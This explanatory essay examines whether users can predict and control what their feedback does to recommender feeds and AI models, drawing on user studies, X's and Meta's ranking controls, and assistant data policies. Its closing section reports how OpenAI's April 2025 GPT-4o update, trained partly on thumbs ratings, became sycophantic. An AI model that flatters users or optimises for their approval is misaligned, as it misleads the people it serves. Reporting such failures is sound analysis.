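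Adding a model can even make things worse. The horror fan relies on the platform mistaking her for a horror-only user. If the platform adds a fourth model that fits her careful clicking better but produces a feed she likes less, that strategy stops working. She then has to behave even less naturally to get what she wants, and the platform may get fewer clicks than before.

If platforms switch to signals that people don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, Cen and colleagues expect a repeating cycle in which users find out and start to manage those signals too. They recommend giving users a reason to be honest instead. They call an algorithm trustworthy if a user can't do better by being strategic and an honest user gets at least some minimum benefit. A platform can move towards this by offering several feeds to choose from, or by making feedback easy to give and using it well. The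 horror fan could then say that she likes horror and a few comedies, and be shown that mix.

This complicates the case for predictable feedback. The fan hides part of her taste because she knows exactly what a click will do. A platform that accurately explains a crude system may get less honest feedback than before. Ideally, people could predict that honest feedback will serve them well, so they could stop thinking about how the system works.

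The model also assumes that the user knows the platform's algorithm perfectly, which real users don't. Suppose the fan wrongly believes only likes count, so she watches comedies to the end without liking them. If the platform uses watch time, it will recommend comedies to her anyway. Some of the YouTube viewers Mozilla surveyed had made a similar sacrifice by avoiding videos they wanted to see, and they had no way of knowing whether it helped.

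### Does understanding help people correct a system?

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people who understand a recommender can fix it when it goes wrong. The study gave 62 people, aged 18 to 35, an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, then corrected it by giving feedback on individual songs or by telling it to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock".

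All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how the program worked. For example, they learned that it compared artists by the words used to describe them, and where those words came from. Someone who knows this can work out that a rare word such as "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than a common one such as "oldies".

People who had taken the extra lesson scored higher on a test that asked which action would best achieve a given goal, both straight afterwards and five days later. The others didn't improve significantly by using the radio, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the 5.3 of those who had taken the lesson. Practice can therefore make people surer of a folk theory without improving it.

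The lesson had less effect on what people thought of the music. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their stations, and people with higher test scores weren't significantly more satisfied either. People whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but the rise in scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also exist because people who enjoyed the radio paid more attention to it and learned more.

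The extra lesson also had a modest benefit for people's confidence in using unfamiliar software, which rose for 22 of the 30 who took the lesson, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't. Learning how the program worked doesn't seem to have discouraged them.

Satisfaction with music depends on more than feedback, and some participants complained that AuPair had too few songs. Sorting email is easier to judge because each message has a right answer. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 77 people to train a program to sort messages about hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages, and each person had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

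A control group of 37 people could teach the program only by putting messages in the right folder. The other 40 used a version called EluciDebug, which listed the words behind each prediction and how much each one counted. They could add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance, and undo any of these changes. After each action, arrows showed which predictions had become more or less certain.

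The program was simple enough for this to be an honest explanation. It estimated how likely a message was to belong in a folder from the number of messages already there and from how often each of the message's words appeared in them. Dragging a word's bar upwards had the same effect as adding imaginary appearances of the word:

probability of a word in a folder = (real + imaginary appearances of the word) ÷ (real + imaginary appearances of all words)

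Suppose the hockey folder contains 100 words, two of which are "goalie". With no imaginary appearances, the word's probability is 2%. If the user's adjustment adds ten imaginary appearances, the probability becomes 12 ÷ 110, or about 11%, and the system immediately rates every message containing "goalie" as more likely to be about hockey. The user can see the change and reverse it if it was a mistake.

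People using EluciDebug labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the control group, but their programs scored higher on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 (0.85 against 0.77). Each action they took improved the score about twice as much as one in the control group. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, though most missed that the number of messages in each folder mattered.

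EluciDebug gave people better tools as well as explanations, so its results don't prove that understanding made the difference. Telling a program that "goalie" means hockey would help even someone who didn't know how the program used the information. Across all 77 participants, people who understood the program better tended to train it better, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect).

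People who understood less about how their feedback was used could also end up with better programs if they gave more of it. The researchers later retrained everyone's programs using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The control group then scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. For the same number of actions, the control group never did better. So clearer feedback is most valuable when there isn't much of it, as when one person is correcting their own system. A company with millions of clicks may have less need for any one user to understand what a click does.

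Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, came closer to separating the effect of the explanations from that of the tools. They gave 180 people recruited online the same hockey and baseball task, with 20 emails each, and analysed data from 178 of them. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, and others saw no explanation. Within each group, some couldn't give feedback, some could correct the program's label and some could suggest three important words.

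The program didn't learn from people's feedback during the study. When the researchers applied the feedback afterwards, corrected labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing people an explanation changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This suggests that most of EluciDebug's benefit came from its better tools, although the two experiments aren't fully comparable. Three highlighted words are a much less detailed explanation than EluciDebug's. And because the program in the 2020 study didn't change as people used it, they couldn't try a correction, see its effect and try a better one. Seeing the effect of each correction may have helped EluciDebug's users more than any explanation of how the program worked.

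Telling people how their feedback is used may also keep them giving it. Kulesza and colleagues made it a design principle to honour feedback at all times. They cite a study of thermostats that learn from their owners, in which people gave less feedback if the thermostat appeared to disregard it. This supports the claim that predictability produces better signals, but the lack of a visible response discouraged the owners, and they might not have needed to know how the thermostat learned.

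### Feeling in control

How people feel about a system is a poor guide to whether they can predict or control it. In the same experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted the program less, while those who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. Among people who saw explanations, 81% gave reasons that amounted to the program not being good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. Many of them complained that it relied on the wrong words.

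The researchers had expected explanations to be especially frustrating for people who couldn't respond to them. People who received explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated, but only because the effects of the two conditions added together. There was no sign that either effect was larger when both conditions were present. Based on the published statistics, explanations accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in frustration and feedback for roughly 8%.

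A second experiment with another 180 people used a program that was right about 94% of the time. Explanations no longer had a significant effect on frustration, and 80% of the people who saw them thought the program was good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't. So explanations made people think worse of a bad program and better of a good one, as they should. A company that judged explanations by user satisfaction might remove them from a bad product, where users need them most.

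The first experiment also found something like a placebo effect. Participants trusted the program more if they could give feedback, although their feedback had not changed it. The researchers had told them that the program would use the feedback later, so they were not simply imagining an effect, but nothing the program had done so far justified the extra trust.

Mozilla used its placebo button to find out what YouTube would have recommended anyway, while *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) used placebo settings to test how satisfied people were with a social media feed. People were more satisfied when the feed had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

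Giving feedback can also make people trust a system less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan ran a controlled experiment with a simulated program that detected objects in images. People who gave feedback trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than people who didn't, even when its accuracy improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), from Ragan's group at the University of Florida, reports the same drop in three experiments, for tasks that have an objectively correct answer, again regardless of whether the program improved.

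It's not obvious why feedback raised trust in the email experiment and lowered it in the image experiment. One possibility is that correcting a program makes people pay attention to its mistakes. In the email experiment, everyone had to say what each message was about, so even people who couldn't correct the program had reason to notice its errors. Still, people who suggested words thought the weaker program was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, although they trusted it more. Asking for feedback may lower people's opinion of a system as it is now but make them more hopeful that it could improve.

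These results make surveys a bad way to find out whether feedback is predictable. People can feel more satisfied because of a control that does nothing, and can lose trust in a program that is learning from them. The people who didn't take the extra lesson on AuPair wrongly felt that they understood it almost as well as those who did. A platform may truthfully report that users feel in control of their feed even if its buttons barely work.

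A better test is to ask people what will happen and then check. Smith-Renner and colleagues showed people an email that the program had got wrong and asked how it would label the email next time. Of the people who had given no feedback, 53% thought the program would now get the email right, although they had taught it nothing. One explained that the program would "take what it did wrong, learn from it", and only 13% of this group pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. People who believe that a system corrects itself have little reason to correct it, and may not notice that their feedback has no effect.

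The same kind of test would work for a feed. Researchers could ask people how many of their next 50 recommendations will be about gambling if they press "Not interested" once, and how many if they don't. They could then compare these forecasts with the results for groups who do and don't press it. If people expect a drop from 15 to 2 and the usual drop is from 15 to 13, they can't predict the button's effect, even if they are satisfied with it.

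### What might differ with AI assistants

The music players, email sorter and image detector in these experiments are much simpler than a language-model assistant. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) notes that there has been little research on how people think a task-oriented dialogue system works (one that helps with a job such as making a booking), or on how those ideas affect how they use it. Some of the older results seem more likely than others to apply to language-model assistants.

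People would probably still give more feedback if they knew it counted. Pressing thumbs-up on an answer takes as little effort as liking a song, and someone who expects a better assistant in return has a similar motive. But the listeners in the music experiment expected the reward within minutes and for themselves. If a rating goes into training a shared model, any improvement comes months later and mostly benefits other people. The music study by Cen and colleagues also included people who thought they were only helping researchers learn about public taste, and they rated fewer songs.

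EluciDebug is harder to imitate with a large language model. Its explanation was accurate because the program added up evidence from a few dozen words, and a user could change the weight of any of them. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one controls wordiness. An assistant can explain its reasoning fluently, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Kulesza and colleagues warn against explanations that make a system look simpler than it is, because their earlier research found that people trusted such explanations less and were less likely to pay attention to them.

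The belief that systems correct themselves could well be stronger with assistants. Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that people would expect a program to improve if it explained itself, because it would seem to be reflecting on its mistakes as a person would. They found no such effect, but their explanations were only highlighted words. An assistant that is told about a mistake can apologise, say what went wrong and promise to do better. This gives people much more reason to think that it has learned something, whether or not it behaves differently in the next conversation.

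## X's published ranking code and Meta's "Your Algorithm"

A company can try to make a feed respond more predictably to feedback by publishing its ranking rules or by letting people say in words what they want to see. X, formerly Twitter, has released ranking code several times. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has been adding a control called "Your Algorithm" to its apps since late 2025.

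### The weights Twitter published in 2023

In March 2023, Twitter released much of the code behind its main feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from other accounts. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, the standard form described earlier, but Twitter published the weights.

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent analysis of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, a commentary on a later release, gives the highest and lowest 2023 weights as 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and about −369 for a report.

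Suppose the system is ranking a friend's photo of a dog and a stranger's provocative post about politics for the same person. The probabilities below are invented, and the real formula included other reactions.

| Reaction | Weight | Dog photo: chance | Dog photo: score | Political post: chance | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
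| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
| Total | | | 0.235 | | 0.836 |

The political post scores more than three times as much, even though the person is five times as likely to like the photo. Someone who replies to an irritating post to tell its author off is therefore probably attracting more such posts than they would by liking it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* drew the more hopeful lesson that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", because the formula gave it a high weight.

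### What the weights leave out

People can't predict from the weights what a particular press will do. When someone likes the dog photo, the like becomes part of their history, and a trained model uses that history to estimate how likely they are to like, answer or report each new post. The like doesn't add 0.5 to the score of the next dog photo. Under the same published formula, it might raise the predicted chance of liking the next dog photo from 20% to 21%, or to 40%, or raise it only for photos by that friend.

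Small changes in these estimates can also reverse the order. If the model estimated the chance of a report at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the political post's score would fall to 0.098 and the dog photo would come first. People can't tell from their own behaviour whether they would report one such post in a thousand or three.

Even readers of the code disagreed about the weights. In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. A weight of 13.5 makes a reply worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets. Twitter may have changed the number. The Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that the company had already updated the file once since releasing it, and warned that platforms often adjust such weights.

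The NYU center also found that the release lacked some key parameters, the data and the "model weights". Model weights are the numbers inside the trained model that determine the probabilities, and they are different from the weights in the table. Without them, an outsider with the formula still couldn't calculate a real post's score.

### What X published in 2026

X released the code for a new ranking system in January 2026 and a major update on 15 May. The feed now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, adapted from the Grok model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the documentation for the May version, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers used to choose many of the facts that went into the ranking model. The new model infers what matters from the person's history of likes,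 replies, shares and other actions.

The score is still the sum of each reaction's predicted probability times its weight. The documentation lists 15 reactions that the model predicts, including replying, watching a video, lingering on a post, pressing "Not interested" and muting the author. It describes likes, reposts and shares as raising a post's score, and blocks, mutes and reports as lowering it. But it gives no numbers for the weights, so a reader can tell whether a reaction raises or lowers the score, but not by how much.

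X left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). An independent walk-through of the May code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the weights as live settings, which X can change without changing the code. Anyone who learned the weights would therefore have to keep checking whether they had changed.

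Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) reported that X published more code in August and would consider changes proposed by outsiders. A table circulating online, supposedly copied from X's public code, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and "Not interested" −43.2. If those numbers are genuine, a 1% chance that someone will press "Not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.43, almost as much as a 100% chance of a like would raise it. People could then read the weights again, but the probabilities would be no easier to foresee than in 2023.

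John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget the January release gave only a "pretense" of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. He thinks decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers don't fully understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, said the old system counted actual likes and replies, while the new one uses Grok's predictions. But the 2023 formula also used predicted probabilities, so the change is smaller than he suggests. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, German media researchers also found the release not very meaningful, partly because it is unclear what data the AI relies on.

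Reading the code can't settle a dispute over whether X's ranking system pushes down posts with links. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* argues that the trained model does so even though the code contains no rule for this. This is possible. If people rarely reply to posts with links, a model that predicts replies will give those posts low scores. To find out, someone would have to compare how the real system treats similar posts with and without links.

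After the January release, Lazzaroni complained that researchers had the code but no model to run it with. The May update includes a small trained model, so outsiders can now run the process from start to finish. However, this model is smaller than the one that ranks people's actual feeds and may respond quite differently to a like.

Some of the code is easy to understand. Before ranking posts, X removes those by authors the user has blocked or muted, those containing words the user has muted, and those the user has already seen. Someone who mutes the word "election" can therefore predict that posts containing it will stop appearing in this feed, without knowing the ranking weights. They can also predict that posts about the election that don't use the word may still get through. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a post about the election can't predict nearly as much, because the model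 has to infer whether they object to the subject, the author or the tone.

### Meta's earlier buttons

Meta has mostly described what its controls do instead of publishing code. In October 2022 it gave Facebook users two buttons, "Show more" and "Show less". According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), "Show more" would temporarily raise the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" would temporarily lower the post's score. Meta has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested".

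This is clearer than YouTube's promise that feedback will "help to inform" recommendations, because people learn from it that the effect will wear off. But "temporarily" could mean an hour or a month. A person trying to avoid gambling posts would need to press the button again when the effect ended, and if they didn't know when that was, they might conclude that the button had never worked. A temporary effect is useful, though, to someone who pressed the wrong button.

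Other Meta controls are more exact. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, explains that people can "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days or hide those containing particular words or emojis, such as "steak" for a vegetarian. The same page states only that the recommendation systems take "Interested" and "Not interested" into account. Meta can promise more about the snooze because it is a fixed rule, while the effect of "Not interested" depends on what the ranking model predicts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that Meta frequently changes its models and signals, so those predictions can change even if the person does nothing.

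Meta wanted direct feedback because behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. In a post about the 2022 buttons, Meta described users who liked a post and then asked to see less of that kind of content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) quantifies the problem. Meta surveyed randomly chosen people as they watched short videos, asking "How well does this video match your interests?" Its earlier rules of thumb for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the interests they identified were wrong.

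In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the posts people would have seen in a chronological feed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, but people didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may have favoured posts people already agreed with. YouTube's spokeswoman had raised a similar worry about echo chambers when she defended the limits of "Not interested".

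### How "Your Algorithm" works

Meta began testing "Your Algorithm" on Instagram in October 2025 and opened it to all American users of Reels, Instagram's short videos, that December. As Social Media Today described it at the time, tapping an icon brings up a list of topics. People can add or remove topics, or tap one to see examples of the videos it covers.

The examples help because people disagree about which videos are similar, a problem Mozilla ran into when it tested YouTube's buttons. Someone who removes "gaming" may want to stop seeing videos of people playing games but keep reviews of new games. They can look at the examples first to check what the system counts as gaming.

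The list also lets people see a mistake before they try to correct it. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. With only a "Not interested" button, this person would have to reject posts one at a time and guess why they were appearing. If the illness is on a list of interests, they can see why the posts are appearing and remove it from the list.

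Instagram extended the control to its main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Many people would consider that the most natural request, but they have to use other controls for it, such as a chronological feed or a list of favourite accounts.

The Facebook version, which Meta announced on 13 October 2026, also accepts requests in people's own words. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a list of interests that Facebook generates from people's activity in the app, and a chatbot where they can type what they want to see more of. Facebook won't grant every request; *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) qualifies the offer with "Within reason, of course." Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a similar request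 feature called "Dear Algo".

Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, which makes it much easier to tell whether a request has worked. Someone who asks for hiking videos and sees several a minute later has good reason to think the request worked.

Trattner points out that Meta combines a typed request with what the system has already learned, and he asks what happens when the request conflicts with what the person does afterwards. Hutchinson reports, from the explainer that Meta's engineers published on 10 November, that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. A person who adds hiking might see a lot of it at first and then less, without having changed anything.

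### How a request can compete with past behaviour

CTRL-Rec, a system designed by Carroll and colleagues, combines a user's typed request with a recommender's usual signals. Meta's design may differ, but the same conflict between request and signals would arise in any system that uses both.

CTRL-Rec uses a large language model to estimate how the user would judge an item, given their request. If the request is "more hiking, less about illness", a video of a mountain trail gets a high mark and one about symptoms gets a low one. That mark joins the ranking formula as one more term:

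new score = usual score + *w* × fit with the request

A platform may have billions of items, and asking a large language model about each one would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a smaller model to imitate the large model's judgements. The smaller model turns requests and items into lists of numbers that a computer can compare quickly, so it is fast enough to influence the shortlist as well as the final ranking. Influencing the shortlist matters because a request for hiking videos is useless if none of them reach it.

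Suppose two weeks of anxious viewing have given an illness video a usual score of 0.9, while a hiking video has 0.5. The illness video's fit with the request is 0.1, and the hiking video's is 0.9. If *w* is 0.3, the new scores are 0.93 and 0.77, so the illness video still comes first. If *w* is 1, they are 1.0 and 1.4, so the hiking video comes first. The order changes when *w* passes 0.5. A user who types the request doesn't know *w*, so they can be confident about the direction of the effect but not about whether it will be large enough to notice.

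The result of a temporary boost depends on what the person does while it lasts. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and later drops to 0.3. If the usual scores haven't changed, the illness video returns to the top when the boost ends. But if the person has been watching the hiking videos and ignoring the others, the hiking video's usual score might have risen to 0.8 and the illness video's fallen to 0.6. The new scores would then be 1.07 and 0.63, and the hiking video would stay on top.

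A boost of this kind works well for people whose behaviour matches their request, but badly for someone who wants to stop watching something and keeps watching it, like the person trying to give up gambling in the TikTok example. A platform could treat an explicit request to see less of something as binding until the person withdraws it, and some laws now address how platforms must treat such choices. However, people forget what they have asked for, and someone who excluded football after a painful defeat might wonder a year later where it went. Showing people a list of their current requests would largely solve this problem.

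### Would predictable rules help people game the system?

X's "security reasons" are a version of the common objection that people will exploit any rule they can predict. Under the 2023 weights, for example, a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like, which gave anyone seeking an audience a reason to provoke replies and answer as many as possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute named gaming as a potential risk of the release.

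Soon after X published its code in January 2026, Engadget found users posting long threads of advice for creators. One thread, with more than 350,000 views, said X would reward people who "conversate". Others recommended posting video or never changing the subject. Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the code. The release increased interest in gaming the feed, but these threads don't show that anyone succeeded.

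A platform can sometimes publish a rule and still protect it from gaming. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* interprets a minimum video length in the May code as one such defence. Creators who know the minimum can make their videos slightly longer, but that does them little good if viewers still lose interest.

Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either, because people can influence a feed with only a rough idea of how it works. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Some users organise campaigns to like and share posts by people whose work they think the algorithm suppresses, which they can do without knowing the exact weight of a like.

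Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to examine when such campaigns work. They model a recommender that has only some of each person's reactions and predicts the rest from the strongest patterns across all users. If most readers like popular books and a few like obscure ones, the minority's taste may be too weak a pattern to affect the predictions, and the system will then recommend popular books to everyone.

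Readers in the majority can help the system learn a minority's taste by deliberately rating an obscure book higher than they think it deserves. If they raise the ratings enough, the system picks up that taste and starts recommending books the minority likes. If they raise them too much, the system treats the helpers as lovers of obscure books and gives them worse recommendations. The paper proves that under the right conditions, some people gain and nobody loses. The platform can also benefit, whether it wants accurate recommendations or more activity, so a campaign that its members see as a protest may help the company.

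The researchers tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people log and review books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, then trained it again on altered records in which a group of mainstream readers had also logged obscure books. Recommendations for readers who preferred obscure books improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But the group was unrealistically large. It included 80% of the readers who were mainly interested in the 30 most popular books.

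This weakens the objection, since some of what a company might call gaming makes recommendations better. But the same mechanism can do harm. Fedorova and colleagues note that their approach could also be used to study bots and organised negative reviews. A recommender can't easily distinguish a campaign for a neglected author from one a publisher paid for, because both involve people praising books for reasons other than taste.

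All these campaigns depend on one person's feedback changing what others see. A control that affects only the user's own feed offers much less to exploit. A spammer who tells Facebook they love hiking changes only the videos they see themselves. Meta could tell everyone exactly how long an added interest lasts without helping the spammer reach anyone else.

The protection isn't complete. If many people ask for hiking, creators have a reason to make unrelated videos look like hiking videos, for example by adding misleading captions. Platforms already face this problem with search, and they can respond by judging the video itself as well as its caption. A more serious problem is that a platform may also use people's requests to train the shared model, in which case a thousand fake accounts asking for the same thing could affect what strangers see. For a control to be safe to explain, the company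 has to confine its effects to the personal profile, or at least limit how much any group of accounts can change the shared model.

Viewers and creators also need different information. Creators want to know what makes a post spread, and the weights help with that. A viewer pressing "Not interested" would learn more from a message such as "People who press this usually see about half as many posts on this topic for the next 30 days". Platforms could produce this estimate by running an experiment like Mozilla's on their own users, in which some presses have no effect. The figure would be an average, so it would be wrong for some people, and it would need updating whenever the ranking model changed. But it would tell viewers how strong the effect usually is and how long it lasts, which they can't learn from the weights. It would also be of little use to anyone trying to make a post spread.

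## ChatGPT's thumbs buttons and the April 2025 update

A user who presses thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer supplies data for a model that serves hundreds of millions of people, and may never notice a difference in their own conversations, whereas asking Facebook for more hiking videos changes the user's own feed. OpenAI used thumbs ratings to train the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025.

### What a rating sends

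ChatGPT users can keep their conversations out of training by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that rating a response makes the whole conversation available for training even when the setting is off. If someone spends an hour describing the end of their marriage and then gives a thumbs-up to a clear explanation of a court form, the whole hour becomes available for training, even though the rating was only about the form.

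The thumbs buttons stay on the screen after a person opts out of training, which has puzzled some users. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, one person asked other subscribers who had disabled training whether they could still see the buttons. Someone replied that they could, and that they had found no clear detail on the help page about how ChatGPT uses the feedback. At least one version of the feedback form, shown in a screenshot in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, includes a note that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train models.

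That page is for organisations that build products on OpenAI's models, and they get more protection than ordinary users. In the tool where their staff try out models, the thumbs-down button appears only if the account's owner has agreed to share feedback.

Claude's users are in much the same position as ChatGPT's. The conversation stored with a rating includes any custom styles and preferences, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the person copied it into the chat. Anthropic may train on this feedback and mentions no exception for people who have declined training. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms, also interprets the opt-out as not covering content that a user explicitly reports. Anthropic doesn't normally train on its business customers' chats, but it treats a rating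 as permission to do so. An employee who gives one answer a thumbs-up could therefore allow Anthropic to train on a conversation about their employer's plans.

Feedback on Google's assistant, Gemini, can include more than the conversation on the screen. When people turn off a setting called Keep Activity, Google stops using their future chats to improve its models, unless they send feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that this feedback includes the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploaded files and data from connected apps in those chats. Specially trained teams review the material. Someone who complains about a recipe in the evening could therefore also send reviewers the questions they asked about a rash that morning.

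| Assistant | What feedback sends | Can it be used for training after an opt-out? | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation | Yes | No separate period given for rated chats |
| Claude | The whole conversation, with styles and preferences | Apparently, since Anthropic states no exception | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini, with Keep Activity off | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Yes | Up to 3 years |

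A rating can be hard to take back. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists an exception for conversations already separated from the person's account. Google keeps chats its reviewers have seen, even if the person later deletes their activity. All three companies describe separating feedback or reviewed chats from people's identities, which protects privacy but presumably makes one person's rating harder to find and remove.

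These policies describe what a rating sends in much more detail than what it changes. It isn't always clear whose answers a rating can affect. OpenAI has separate settings for memory, which personalises one person's answers, and training, which improves the model for everyone. But if Google's Keep Activity setting is on, feedback becomes part of a person's saved activity, which Google can use both to personalise Gemini and to train its models, depending on the person's settings and region. A thumbs-down could therefore affect one person's answers, everyone's, or both.

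### What people think happens to their input

Users have come up with their own explanations where information is missing. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and asked them to explain, with drawings, how it handled what they typed. The questions were about their input in general rather than the thumbs buttons.

Eight people thought of their input as an indicator of quality. They believed the system used it to judge whether people were satisfied and learned to give more answers like the successful ones. One of them imagined human reviewers labelling old answers as good or bad and deciding which ones ChatGPT could use again. Ten others thought of their input as training data that could influence later answers or even appear in them. Eight of the ten believed it went into a model shared by all users, and two believed it went into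 a model of their own.

The two who believed in a personal model had understandable reasons. One had noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better during a conversation. Answers can improve this way without any training, because the model can draw on everything earlier in the conversation. The other avoided sharing her account in case someone else's messages spoiled the model she thought she had trained.

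Both of the main theories are partly right about thumbs ratings. The thumb is a quality score, and the rated conversation can become training data. People who think only of the score are likely to overlook the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that people with this theory had trouble imagining how a model could memorise personal details and repeat them to a stranger. One couldn't see how a postcode in her question could affect anyone else's answer. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to check what a conversation contains before rating it.

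Fourteen of the 19 interviewees had never heard that they could opt out of training. One of the other five, a paying subscriber, was surprised that OpenAI trained on his conversations by default, because he thought his subscription should have exempted him. The sample was small, and the proportions may well have changed since the interviews, which date from ChatGPT's early days.

### What a feedback form should explain

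Designers have started to treat this confusion as a fault in the product. For the eBay project described earlier, Frik and colleagues wrote 11 criteria for judging a feedback form. One of them, "Clarity of the Process", requires that people know what will happen as a result of their feedback. Twenty-four eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, then used the criteria to assess 12 AI products. Each person assessed three.

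The staff had to judge whether a user could tell what information went with the feedback, such as an email address or the entire chat, and who would see it. They also considered whether it was clear what would happen next, including whether the AI's answers would change for this user or for everyone, and whether a complaint could get another user into trouble. These criteria cover several of the five questions set out at the start, especially whom the feedback affects, but not how strongly or for how long.

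Frik and colleagues recommend a brief notice next to the "Submit" button, with a link to a page only about feedback. The links they found usually led to policies for the whole product, which rarely explained what happened to feedback. When they tested their own form on 13 eBay users, many expected it to send the AI's output and the steps that led to the problem. Only two mentioned that it might send other data, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that it would include a record of the session, partly because it wasn't clear how far back the record went. Gemini's 24 hours would probably surprise many people for the same reason.

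They also recommend telling people what they personally stand to gain, such as more customised recommendations, because "model improvements" sounds like a benefit to the company. That is good advice for a form whose answers feed a personal profile. But if ratings go only to a shared model, promising customised results would encourage people to expect something the button doesn't do. eBay, which wants more feedback, funded the work and employs two of the paper's four authors.

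With a form that met every criterion, OpenAI could have told ChatGPT's users in April 2025 where their ratings were going, but not what the ratings would do to the model, because the company didn't know.

### How the April 2025 update went wrong

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one model. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects the resulting model.

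The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't explain what the primary signal was. OpenAI also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

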